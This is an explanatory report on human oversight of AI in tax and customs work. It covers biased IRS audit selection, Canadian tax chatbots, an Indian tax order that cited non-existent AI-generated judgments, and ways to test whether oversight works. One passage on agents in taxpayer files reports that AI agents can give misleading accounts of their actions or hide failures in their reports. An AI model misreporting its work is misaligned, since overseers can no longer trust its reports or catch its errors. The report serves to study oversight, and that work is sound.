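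The father's race isn't in the file the reviewer sees. Even if she guessed it from his name, she couldn't identify a disparity without knowing how many Black claimants and how many others the software had passed over, and how much tax each group had underpaid. The plumber who hid half of his income isn't in her pile. No single file contains an error she could correct, because the disparity comes largely from what the IRS set the software to look for.

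Excluding a variable is a weak control on its own. The IRS did not use race in its selection, but a racial disparity appeared anyway. To detect such a disparity, someone has to compare the groups, which requires recording or estimating the characteristic that the selection system must ignore.

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. He said the IRS was evaluating broader aims for audit selection and would make changes before the next filing season. In September, the agency announced that it would shift attention towards high earners and large businesses and improve its EITC audits.

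GAO reported that by April 2024 the IRS's own research had confirmed the disparity and pointed to limited data and outdated models as possible causes. GAO also found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS reviewed the program regularly, but those reviews could miss unfair selection because they did not fully examine the data and assumptions that could cause it.

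### Who bears the audits across incomes

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the same random audits to study income. Vertical equity means properly accounting for relevant differences between people, here between rich and poor. After 2010, the IRS audited people with incomes of about $6,700 to $26,000 more often than people in any higher tenth of the income distribution. But in the random audits, errors became more frequent as income rose and were largest at the top.

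A more accurate model did not solve this. When the researchers trained more flexible models to predict whether a return was wrong by at least $200, accuracy improved but audits shifted from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When the models instead predicted the size of the error, audits shifted strongly towards high-income taxpayers and revenue rose. Hypothetical cases A and B in the first section illustrate this difference, as A was more likely to be wrong but B was worth more to check.

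Standard techniques for making algorithms fairer narrowed some of the differences between income groups but sharply reduced revenue. Changing what the model predicted did more for both fairness and revenue. Analysts can build either model, but whoever sets the aims of enforcement should choose between them.

Audit costs have the opposite effect. Black and colleagues found that maximising the return on each dollar the IRS spends would concentrate audits almost entirely on people with lower incomes, because the agency can audit them cheaply by post. Elzayn and colleagues report that an audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

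Selecting returns by total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of business returns in these audits from 3% to 93%. According to the researchers' averages, the underpayment on a selected return would rise from about $6,000 to about $10,000, but the cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to $345. Each dollar spent on examiners would then uncover about $30 of underpaid tax, while each dollar spent on the current audits uncovers about $150 in overclaimed credits alone.

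An authority that judges its managers by yield per hour can therefore end up auditing the poor without anyone choosing to. If it prefers the fairer and larger yield, it also needs examiners who can audit a business. That takes money, and the IRS had been losing such staff. The number of examiners who audit in person fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 15% for those who work by post.

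### Checking the people above the loop

Managers can neglect their controls, just as an official can approve a list without reading it. An outside body can check for such neglect by managers. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which reports to parliament, examined how the Australian Taxation Office governed its AI in 2024 and judged the arrangements "partly effective".

The tax office had 43 models of its own in use that May, for purposes such as assessing the risk of non-compliance. Its rules required a data ethics assessment, but 74% of the models in use did not have a completed one. It had no clearly defined process for testing and approving models from design to deployment, and its central management did not know enough about where the organisation was using AI.

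The auditors looked more closely at 14 models that the office had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. They found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for these models as a group. For its models on work-related expenses, the office had tested for two possible biases and done some monitoring, but its regular reports included no baseline, so managers couldn't tell what difference the models had made.

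The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to introduce monitoring across the organisation by December 2026. Meanwhile, models already in use could drift, and staff might not notice. This is also a problem for Green's proposal, because its first stage depends on agencies producing evidence that the tax office had often failed to collect even for its own use.

An external audit of this kind can establish whether an assessment exists and who is responsible for it. To establish whether the models choose the right taxpayers, the auditors would need to test them on cases with known answers. The ANAO plans to do more technical audits but says it still has to build the skills for them.

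## Oversight of chatbots and generated text

Auditors can test a tax chatbot more easily than a risk score because they can ask it questions they already know the answers to. Day-to-day supervision is harder because the chatbot generates a new answer each time, and usually no official reads that answer. The right form of oversight depends on who sees the generated text before it has an effect.

| Use | Example | Who reads the text first | Suitable arrangement |
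|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Tells a restaurant owner which receipts to declare | Only the owner | Above the loop |
| Staff assistant | Drafts a tax assessment | The official who signs it | In the loop |
| Agent | Requests a document, updates the file and closes the case | Possibly nobody | In the loop for steps that are hard to undo, on the loop for the rest |

(An agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself.)

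### Why officials can't approve every answer

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, reports that the agency's chatbot answered over 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025. If officials spent two minutes approving each answer, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for those five months.

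A large tax authority could afford that. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) still had about 3,500 call-centre staff at the end of May. But in two minutes, an official can only check whether an answer reads sensibly. Looking up the rule might take ten minutes, which would require about 300 people, and more in the weeks before the filing deadline. The restaurant owner would also have to wait for her answer, so the chatbot would have little advantage over email.

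Human oversight also adds to the cost of a chatbot. According to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025), the Canada Revenue Agency has spent just over C$18 million on its chatbot since 2018, and people have asked it more than 18 million questions. That is roughly a dollar per question. If an official paid C$30 an hour spent two minutes on each question, the cost would double.

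Having staff approve a chatbot's answers would not guarantee that the answers were correct. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that auditors who telephoned the agency with general questions about individual taxes got accurate answers only 17% of the time. If the same staff approved the chatbot's answers without better training or reference material, they could let many errors through and might replace some right answers with wrong ones.

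### Controlling answers that nobody checks

Officials therefore control a public chatbot mostly from above the loop, starting with the texts it may use. Typically, the software searches a set of approved pages, passes the most relevant passages to the language model and instructs it to answer from them. The CRA's chatbot draws on the Canadian government's website, Canada.ca. In autumn 2025 the agency was expanding the chatbot's sources from 6,000 pages to over 18,000, which lets it answer more questions but gives officials three times as many pages to keep correct.

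A separate Canadian service, AI Answers, covers the whole federal government. It downloads the relevant pages when it receives a question, so its answers don't depend on an old copy, but they can still be wrong if the page itself is out of date. During trials described by the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which runs the service, the employment department discovered that one of its pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms. The remedy was to correct the page, which also helps people who never use the chatbot.

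The next control is a set of rules for refusing questions. The Canada Revenue Agency page *CRA's online chat services* tells users that the chatbot can't answer questions about their own accounts and asks them not to enter personal details. The chatbot should also refuse topics that its sources don't cover. This makes it less useful, so a manager has to decide how many answerable questions it may refuse for each wrong answer prevented.

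After a refusal, the owner needs to reach a person. Inside the CRA's online accounts, the chatbot can pass a user to a member of staff, along with a summary of the conversation. The summary saves time, but if it omits the June purchase, the staff member may answer the wrong question. These staff work only on weekdays and don't deal with business income, so the restaurant owner would have to telephone. In 2024–25, callers waited 31 minutes on average to reach a person, and the telephone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering callers a person to speak to.

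Officials then have to find out how often the answers are wrong. Nardi reports that, when parliamentarians asked, the CRA replied that it couldn't determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. An exact count does require that, but managers only need an estimate, which they can get from a random sample. If experts score 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find 900 correct, the true accuracy is probably within two percentage points of 90%. Managers should also have experts score additional transcripts on rare subjects where errors are expensive, because a random 1,000 may include only a few about a dead relative's estate, for example.

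Reading transcripts achieves little if nobody acts on the results, as the CRA's telephone service shows. The agency reviewed more than 132,000 recorded calls in 2024–25 and reported spending 130,000 hours on these reviews, but the auditors found that they led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. When a reviewer noticed that a caller had received wrong information, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

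An agency may be unable to contact a person who received a wrong answer from its chatbot. The CRA tells users that it does not store their chat history, although it keeps their questions temporarily to improve the service. An official who finds a wrong answer about June receipts can correct the source page or the chatbot's instructions, then ask the question again in 20 wordings. She can warn the restaurant owner only if the agency publishes a notice and the owner reads it.

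Some corrections can be quick. When the Canadian government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, the AI Answers team added special instructions within the hour and tested questions as soon as the budget pages appeared. But if a team can't fix an error quickly, it should withdraw the chatbot from that topic and show people the official page instead. As with a risk score, managers should set the error rate that triggers withdrawal before they see the results.

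### What a low hand-over rate leaves out

Authorities often report how many chatbot conversations end without a human adviser. Mittra and colleagues cite 62% for HMRC's digital assistant, which comes to about 3.4 million interactions in 2024. The figure includes people who got a correct answer, people who believed a wrong one and people who gave up, but it doesn't show how many were in each group.

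A hypothetical comparison shows how misleading the measure can be.

| Out of 100 questions | Bold chatbot | Cautious chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to an adviser | 20 | 45 |
| Answered correctly | 64 | 52 |
| Answered wrongly | 16 | 3 |

The bold chatbot gives five times as many wrong answers as the cautious one, but a manager who judged them by hand-overs alone would choose it, because it sends fewer than half as many people to an adviser. Whether the cautious one is better depends on what people ask, since a wrong answer about office opening hours wastes an afternoon but one about registering for VAT can lead to years of unpaid tax.

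According to the CRA's briefing notes, chatbot sessions eliminate phone calls that taxpayers might otherwise have made. Some sessions surely do, but a wrong answer may also lead to a call six months later, when the taxpayer receives an unexpected bill. To measure the saving, the agency would need to know how many users later called about the same matter, which is difficult when it does not record who they are.

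User ratings are not a good measure of accuracy either. Over the three AI Answers trials, measured accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7%, but the share of positive feedback fell from 88% to 65%. The third trial covered more complex topics, which may explain some of the fall. People may also dislike a correct answer that tells them they don't qualify for a benefit. The Canada.ca Experience Office describes satisfaction in the third trial as still strong.

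### Tests of the Canadian chatbots

The best-known independent test of a tax authority's chatbot used only six questions. The Canadian auditors asked Charlie, the CRA's chatbot, two questions each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while publicly available AI tools answered five accurately. The auditors also said that Charlie's answers tended to be brief and to offer little context.

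The auditors' six questions showed that Charlie could fail on ordinary tax matters, but six are too few to estimate how often it did. Even if the auditors had drawn the questions at random, two correct answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 4% and 78%. The test therefore did not support headlines that called the chatbot wrong "most of the time".

According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, the auditor general, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information about personal income tax. Only two of the six questions concerned business, so this explains at most two of Charlie's four failures. A rule that made Charlie refuse questions outside its material would have prevented some of the wrong answers, even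 without any new information.

The test is also weak evidence about the CRA's present chatbot. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the Charlie in the audit as rule-based. Nardi writes that it was upgraded to a generative version in November 2025, although the agency's figures refer to a generative trial version from April. The agency reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before its release, whereas it had once measured 70% for the older tool.

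| What the testers examined | Who scored the answers | Size of test | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, older version | Auditor general's office | 6 questions | 33% |
| Public AI tools | Auditor general's office | The same 6 questions | 83% |
| CRA's generative chatbot, before release | CRA | Not published in the reply to parliament | About 90% |
| AI Answers, third trial | Its own team and partner departments | 1,155 questions | 96.7% |

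The rows can't be ranked because the questions and scoring differed. AI Answers also isn't a tax service. In its first trial, 22% of questions concerned the CRA, and the published results don't report accuracy for tax separately. Its trials were still a more useful kind of test, because real users asked the questions and experts scored a large share of the answers. In the third trial, however, 174 of the 1,155 assessments came from an AI system that scored similar answers to similar questions.

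An authority's scores for its own answers warrant caution. The auditors re-examined a sample of the CRA's reviews of recorded telephone calls. The agency's reviewers had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer had marked a whole call accurate after assessing a single answer, although other answers in the call were wrong.

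Several AI experts told CFJC Today that it was risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate answers. The auditors' small comparison might suggest the opposite, since the public tools did much better than the staff did on other questions. But the experts' concern applies strongly to oversight, because staff who don't know the right answer can't reliably score the chatbot's.

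Reviewers should also score completeness separately. In the second AI Answers trial, they found errors in 5% of the answers they checked but rated only 80.5% as fully correct and useful. The remaining answers had no recorded error but still needed improvement, for instance because they linked to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. A tax answer can also be accurate but omit the exception that applies to the person asking.

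### When a simple answer changes the law

The American legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have examined this problem in automated guidance, including the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that asks a fixed series of questions before it gives an answer. They use "simplexity" to describe official explanations that present complicated law as simple without revealing its complexity or changing the law.

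A restaurant owner might ask a chatbot whether she can deduct the clothes she wears to work and be told no. This is a fair summary for ordinary clothes, but many tax systems make an exception for protective clothing, which may include her kitchen shoes. If they qualify, she pays slightly too much tax without ever finding out. In other cases the simplified answer may be more generous than the law, and an auditor may later reject a deduction that the chatbot led her to claim.

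Leaflets and automated answers both simplify the law, but Blank and Osofsky are particularly concerned about automated answers because they come at once, seem to address the user's own situation and often carry few qualifications, so the user has little reason to look further. They also point to unequal effects, because someone with a paid adviser can learn about an exception that others miss.

Banning such tools would not solve the problem, because few restaurant owners can work from the text of a tax statute, and many would guess or ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. An authority can reduce the harm by having its chatbot mention that exceptions exist, link to them and ask about facts that would change the answer. These questions help only if people answer them, and in the AI Answers trials some users did not, apparently because they had not scrolled far enough to see them.

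Blank and Osofsky's criticism also reveals a weakness in using approved texts, which limit what a chatbot invents but may omit relevant law. If the official web page leaves out protective clothing, a reviewer who compares the chatbot's answer with the page will mark it correct despite the same omission. At least some of the reviewers who score transcripts should therefore compare the answers with the legislation.

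### Whether taxpayers can rely on a chatbot

Taxpayers generally can't use a chatbot's wrong answer to reduce the tax they legally owe. The CRA warns on its website that its chatbot may be inaccurate and that people use the information at their own risk. According to a tax lawyer cited by CJME, Canadians who file incorrectly after bad advice from the agency's call centres have no legal recourse. Given the warning, people who rely on the chatbot probably have no more protection than those callers.

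The agency can still cancel penalties and interest when they result from incorrect information it provided. It decides case by case, so taxpayers are not entitled to this relief. Suppose the restaurant owner follows a wrong answer, underpays by C$2,000 and later faces C$300 in penalties and interest. The agency might cancel the C$300, but she would still owe the C$2,000. If the answer had instead made her overpay, relief from penalties would not help her.

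American law makes a similar distinction. The IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its incorrect written advice if the taxpayer made a specific written request and supplied accurate information. The Interactive Tax Assistant carries a notice that its answers don't count as such advice.

In England, a court may hold HMRC to a statement that a taxpayer relied on. But since a 1990 case brought by the underwriting agents MFK, the taxpayer has normally had to show that the statement was clear and unqualified and that they had disclosed all the relevant facts. Both conditions are difficult to meet when a chatbot comes with a warning that its answers may be wrong and an instruction not to enter personal details.

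There is a reasonable case for these limits, because Parliament sets the tax and a faulty program should not be able to exempt one restaurant from a tax that its competitors pay. The argument is much weaker for penalties, which punish carelessness or worse, because someone who followed the authority's own answer was hardly careless.

An authority could let users download a dated transcript and promise not to penalise anyone who gave the chatbot accurate facts and followed its answer. Without a transcript, a user would need to have taken a screenshot of the answer months before knowing it would be needed. Some people would word their questions to get a convenient reply, but officials could see this in the transcript. The promise would also give managers a financial reason to find repeated errors.

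### A tax order that cited invented judgments

An official who uses AI to draft a document can check the text before it affects anyone. That check failed in *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*, decided on 6 October 2025. The case came from India's faceless assessment system, in which tax officers and taxpayers normally deal with each other only electronically.

The officer had disallowed some of the company's purchases, saying that a supplier had not answered an official inquiry, although the supplier had confirmed the transaction in a detailed reply with supporting documents. The officer also justified additions to the company's income by relying on three judgments that, in the court's words, "do not exist at all". Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* puts the amount in the disputed order at 27.91 crore rupees, or about 279 million.

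The judges treated the invented cases as the output of AI. As Taxscan reports, they held that officials who decide people's rights must check such results before relying on them. They set aside the assessment, the demand for payment and the notice proposing a penalty. The officer had to issue a new notice, hear the company and give a reasoned decision by the end of the year. The court expressed no view on whether the company owed the tax.

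According to ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws*, the officer issued the order in March, so it stood for about seven months. The company could afford to go to the High Court, but a small trader who received the same order might have assumed that the judgments it cited were real.

The Bengaluru bench of India's income tax tribunal had earlier withdrawn its own order in the Buckeye Trust case because the order cited judgments that did not exist.

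Invented judgments are among the easiest AI errors to catch. An officer can look up three cases in a legal database within minutes, and a program can flag any citation that the database doesn't contain. It takes longer to catch a draft that misstates a real judgment, because somebody has to read the judgment. A citation check would also have missed the mistake involving the supplier's reply, which the officer had to find by comparing the draft with the file. The company would have had good grounds for complaint about that mistake even if every citation had been genuine.

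To make sure an officer has opened the judgments she cites before she signs an order, an authority can require her to attach each one and mark the relevant passage. A supervisor can check these passages in a sample of orders, with extra attention to large bills and to taxpayers who have no lawyer.

### Agents that act in a taxpayer's file

An agent can cause harm without anyone reading or signing a document. Suppose it handles the reply from the mother in an earlier example, who had to prove that her son lives with her. It might read her letter, compare the address with school records, update the file, decide that a document is missing and close the case when it doesn't arrive. Each step looks minor, but if the agent has misread the flat number, every later step may repeat the mistake.

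Tax authorities have described more limited uses so far. Rana (2026) reports in *The CRA says it's using AI* that the Canadian agency has 19 AI systems but does not use them for decisions on personal tax returns. The agency's 2025 briefing notes mention AI that helps staff process applications for the disability tax credit and child benefit. In the United States, the software company Salesforce announced in late 2025 that the IRS would use its Agentforce product in several offices, including the appeals office. Such products can do work as simple as summarising a case, and a tool that does only this is a staff assistant, whatever the supplier calls it. The important facts are which records the software can change and which letters it can send.

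Requiring an official to approve every step may not be as safe as it seems. If agents work on 50 files a day for one official and request approval 12 times per file, she has to make 600 decisions. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that leaves 45 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

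The paper adds that people who supervise agents often assume an agent will follow its plan. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their actions or produce reports that hide a failure. An official who reads only "address verified, case closed" can't tell whether the agent checked the right address. She needs to see the school record and the letter themselves, and a list of changes from the case system rather than from the agent.

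Much of the paper's evidence on agents comes from software developers, and none of its examples concerns tax. A tax authority has an advantage over many developers because it can restrict an agent to a short list of routine steps. But its mistakes are harder to undo, because a family can't recover the months it spent without a benefit the way a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

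The authority can therefore require human approval only for steps that are hard to undo or that harm someone, such as refusing a credit, sending a bill or changing the bank account for a refund. The agent could request a missing document without approval, while an official watches for unusual patterns and can cancel the request. People above the loop would set these permissions and check a sample of completed files, including files where the agent reported no difficulty.

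Even a well-designed division of work may erode the skills of the officials who supervise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* revives the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The paper recommends training, rotating people between tasks and preserving their skills. A benefits office could have each official decide a few files every week without the agent, so that officials can still assess proof of a child's address when the software gets it wrong.

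## How to test whether oversight works

A benefits office can also have its officials decide a few files each week without software and measure how many they get right. The law rarely requires such figures. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an auditor might check whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They expect methods to range from checklists to experiments.

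An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the official has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an official could satisfy every item and still miss every error. In an experiment, officials oversee the system for a set period while researchers count how many wrong outputs the officials detect and correct. This directly measures how well oversight works, but it requires people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one office may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since a software update or new staff could change the result.

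Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. In tax and customs, this could miss the most worrying case, an office where staff tick every box on the checklist without reading the files. These authorities can also test more cheaply than many organisations, because they already learn from audits and inspections whether some of their decisions were right.

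Some questions have no agreed answer. An officer can open a box to check whether the shoes are leather, but whether customs chose the box fairly depends on the definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement as compliant afterwards. Before testing, an authority should therefore write down what it will measure and which result would count as failure.

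A test of oversight should measure whether officers find and correct errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who checked an AI agent's programming work, separates perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted). A staff survey measures only perceived oversight, and a log of opened invoices measures only behavioural oversight. Neither measures effective oversight, because an officer may feel thorough and open every invoice but still release misdeclared goods.

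### Planting known errors

To test officials who review cases, an authority can add files with known answers to their normal work:

1. Collect closed cases in which an audit or inspection established the truth.
2. Give some of them a wrong recommendation, such as a high score for an honest importer, and leave the others correct.
3. Mix copies into the queue without identifying them, and intercept the decisions so that no real importer is affected.
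4. Count the wrong recommendations that officials catch and the right ones that they reject.

Without the second count, an official who rejected everything would appear perfect. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two counts in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

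Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means the official does no better than chance. Two hypothetical officers each review 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 80 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 | 40 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Officer B catches more errors, but mostly because she rejects more of everything. Her caution might suit a search for explosives, but it would be wasteful in a search for unpaid duty on shoes. Even this difference could be partly luck. Gan and Gan calculate that in a test of this size, one person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. In their example, using 400 correct cases instead of 100 would reduce it to about 0.16.

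The test for an officer on the loop must be timed, and it should count an error as caught only if she stops the shipment before the software would have released it.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a program that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. Where spotting the planted error took judgement, the program withheld 70% to 90% of the answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI model had produced by itself. It also withheld at least a third of the answers that the researchers had left unaltered, so it withheld some of the altered answers without detecting the planted error.

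The checker in that study was software, so the percentages don't apply to officers. But there is reason to expect the same problem with people, because a trainer can only invent errors she has thought of. Customs can reduce the problem by using real mistakes, especially those that officers missed at the port and auditors found a year later.

Gan and Gan also recommend testing the same people without the software. They cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at clinics that introduced AI-assisted detection. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths called adenomas 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study could not establish that the doctors had lost skill, since their patients or their effort may also have changed. A customs office that plans to select shipments by hand when its risk engine fails should still test whether its officers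 can.

### Comparing decisions with and without the score

Having officials judge a case before they see the score is also a way to measure automation bias, as the EDPS suggests. Suppose an auditor judges 100 closed cases this way, 20 of which the software scored wrongly, and decides each case again after seeing its score. If the wrong score leads her to change a right answer to a wrong one in eight of those 20, the authority has measured the harm directly. However, writing down her answer first may make her think harder or defend it, so she may resist the score better in the test than in ordinary work.

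Random assignment avoids this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether people awaiting trial must pay cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a recommendation from a risk assessment tool. Judges saw it in 948 cases and decided another 943 without it.

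Comparing randomly assigned groups can show whether a score helps auditors, even though nobody learns the truth about every case. Suppose a tax authority randomly divides 2,000 returns into two equal groups, and auditors choose 100 from each to audit, seeing the score for only one group. They find errors in 40 of the returns they chose with the score and 30 of those they chose without it. The authority doesn't know how many wrong returns either group contained, but random assignment should have made the numbers about equal. The auditors therefore missed about ten fewer wrong returns when they had the score. Taxpayers must not know which group they are in, because that might change how they behave.

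The trial also shows why an override rate alone proves little. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in about 24% of cases, but judges who had not seen it reached a different conclusion in 30% of cases. Most of the overrides could therefore be disagreement that would have occurred anyway, rather than active correction of the tool. Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it slightly more often, but did not significantly change how often they were wrong.

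A very low override rate is equally ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. This would be alarming if the system were wrong in one case out of five, but much less so if it were wrong in one out of 20. To interpret its override rate, a tax authority needs to know how the overridden cases would have turned out, so it should audit a small random sample of the returns that officials removed from the list.

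The Wisconsin design tests whether a score helps officials, and an authority can use this design even where the law requires an official to decide. To test whether officials improve on the score, the authority would have to compare cases that officials review with cases that go straight from the software to an inspection.

### A worked customs example

Suppose a customs administration receives 100,000 declarations, of which 2,000 are irregular. Its model flags 5,000, including 1,000 of the irregular ones. The administration can inspect 2,000 shipments, which officers choose by reading all the flagged declarations.

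| How customs chooses 2,000 of the 5,000 flags | Irregularities found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 400 | 20% |
| Highest scores | 600 | 30% |
| Officers' review | 700 | 35% |

The review adds 300 irregularities compared with a random choice but only 100 compared with the highest scores. The smaller figure is the fair one, because the administration could use the scores without any officer reading the files. (This baseline slightly flatters the software. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) distinguishes methods that must decide as transactions arrive from those that can wait and rank them all. Customs can't hold a year's shipments to find the top 2,000, so a real trial should use the highest scores each day.)

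To show that officers and the model together do better than either alone, customs would also need to know how many irregularities the officers would find on their own.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand that inspecting the highest-scoring shipments would yield 600 irregularities. To find out, the administration could randomly divide the flagged shipments into two groups of 2,500. Officers would choose 1,000 shipments to inspect from one group, and the 1,000 with the highest scores would be inspected in the other. The administration should find about 350 irregularities in the officers' group and 300 in the other. With groups of this size, a measured gap of 50 is compatible with a true gap from about 10 to 90. If it inspected only 100 shipments in each group, the expected gap would be five, and chance could easily hide or reverse it.

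The review also takes time. At six minutes per flag, 5,000 flags take 500 hours, or five hours for each additional irregularity. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the officers could do:

- If an inspection takes two hours, they could carry out 250 more. The 3,000 flags below the top 2,000 contain 400 irregularities. Inspecting the highest-scored of them would probably find between 33 and 75, so the review is the better use of time.
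- If an inspection takes half an hour, they could carry out 1,000 more and should find at least 133. The administration would then do better to drop the review.

These figures depend on the hit rate falling steadily as the score falls. They also give all irregularities equal weight, although one undeclared weapon may matter more than 100 shoe shipments declared under the wrong tariff code.

The other 1,000 irregularities are among the 95,000 unflagged declarations, which reviewers never see. Even perfect reviewers with unlimited inspections could therefore find only half of the total. The administration has to inspect unflagged shipments at random to estimate how many irregularities were never flagged.

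| Unflagged shipments checked | Irregularities it would expect to find | Likely range for the total missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 or 11 | 400 to 1,600 |
| 4,000 | 42 | 700 to 1,300 |
| 9,000 | 95 | 800 to 1,200 |

(The ranges use a common approximation with 95% confidence. For small samples, an exact method gives slightly higher limits.)

Checking 1,000 shipments is enough to show that the model misses many irregularities, but not to tell whether it has got better or worse since last year. Checking only 100 could mislead managers, since there is about a one in three chance of finding no irregularities. Halving the width of the estimated range would take 4,000 checks instead of 1,000, which is twice the administration's entire inspection capacity. The administration could instead check a smaller number each year and combine the results, provided that trade and the model don't change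 much over those years.

### When officers follow the score, or the model is biased

If the officers simply choose the highest scores, they find 600 irregularities, and the 500 hours of review add nothing. Managers who compared the officers' choices only with a random choice would still see 200 more irregularities found and credit the officers for the improvement.

Bias is harder to notice because the total can stay the same. Suppose the model rates new importers as riskier than established ones, although they make errors no more often.

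| | New importers | Established importers |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Irregular | 400 (2%) | 1,600 (2%) |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Irregular among those flagged | 200 | 800 |
| Share of correct declarations flagged | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Inspected after review | 800 | 1,200 |
| Irregularities found | 120 | 580 |
| Share of correct declarations inspected | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The officers again find 700 irregularities, 100 more than they would by inspecting the highest-scoring declarations, so the review passes the earlier test. It also spares many new importers with correct declarations from inspection. But it widens the relative gap between new and established importers. The model was 3.3 times as likely to flag a correct declaration from a new importer as one from an established importer, and after the review such a declaration is 4.4 times as likely to be inspected.

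Inspections find irregularities in 15% of the new importers' shipments and 48% of the others, and this difference in hit rates shows the problem. Managers can calculate the rates from existing inspection results. The comparison is reliable only if officers search both groups equally thoroughly, because searching new importers' shipments more closely would raise their hit rate and hide some of the bias.

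Managers also have to compare unflagged shipments across groups, in case the model misses one group's errors. A random check of 1,000 would include only about 190 declarations from new importers and find about two irregularities among them, so the administration would have to draw a separate, larger sample from each group.

### Testing oversight from above

Random checks of unflagged cases test both the model and the managers above the loop, who should change a rule when the checks reveal a pattern. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. Customs would then have to weight the results by each shipment's chance of selection, as in the IRS simulations.

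The checks themselves can miss errors, as the IRS's random audits do. To estimate how many, a second officer can reinspect some shipments without seeing the first officer's results. If the first officer found ten irregularities in those shipments and the second finds eight, including six of the same ones, the first officer caught 75% of what the second found. Ten is then probably about 75% of the total, which would be about 13. The estimate is too low if both officers overlook the same well-hidden compartment.

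Another test is to replay past failures. An authority takes a fault it already understands, such as a risk rule that nobody updated after a change in the law, and gives the old declarations in date order to analysts who don't know about the fault. It then checks whether and when they report a problem.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows what such a replay can miss. The developers of one working system built on a language model studied 22 of its past failures. Checks based on those failures would have blocked 87% of repeats but none of the new kinds. The researchers also held back four failures while building an automatic checker, which then recognised none of them. A tax authority should likewise keep some old faults out of the design of its controls and use them only for testing. About 70% of the 22 failures were first noticed by a person looking at the output as a user would. In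 tax, complaints and appeals can reveal faults in the same way, so the authority should record who noticed each fault first. If taxpayers usually did, the authority's own monitoring isn't working well.

The replay should include periods when nothing went wrong, because analysts who raise an alarm every month will catch every fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies this principle to AI models that supervise other AI agents. It measures the damage each supervisor prevents and separately counts how often the supervisor steps in on runs that would have succeeded anyway. One supervisor stepped in on eight of 25 such runs.

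The third test measures the time from a fault to its correction. Suppose certain toys need a licence from 1 March, but nobody updates the risk rules. Analysts notice on 12 April and correct the rules on 20 April. If 40 shipments a day pass without a licence check, customs releases 2,000 unchecked shipments in 50 days, including 320 after the analysts noticed the fault. The 42 days before anyone noticed are a monitoring problem, while the eight-day delay that followed suggests that the analysts lacked the authority or staff to act. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, failures that produced plausible but false output went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

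The authority should also record when it reopened the 2,000 cases. It is often unclear when a real fault began, so the authority can also run a drill in which it cuts off a data feed in a test copy of the system and times the response.

### What authorities have measured

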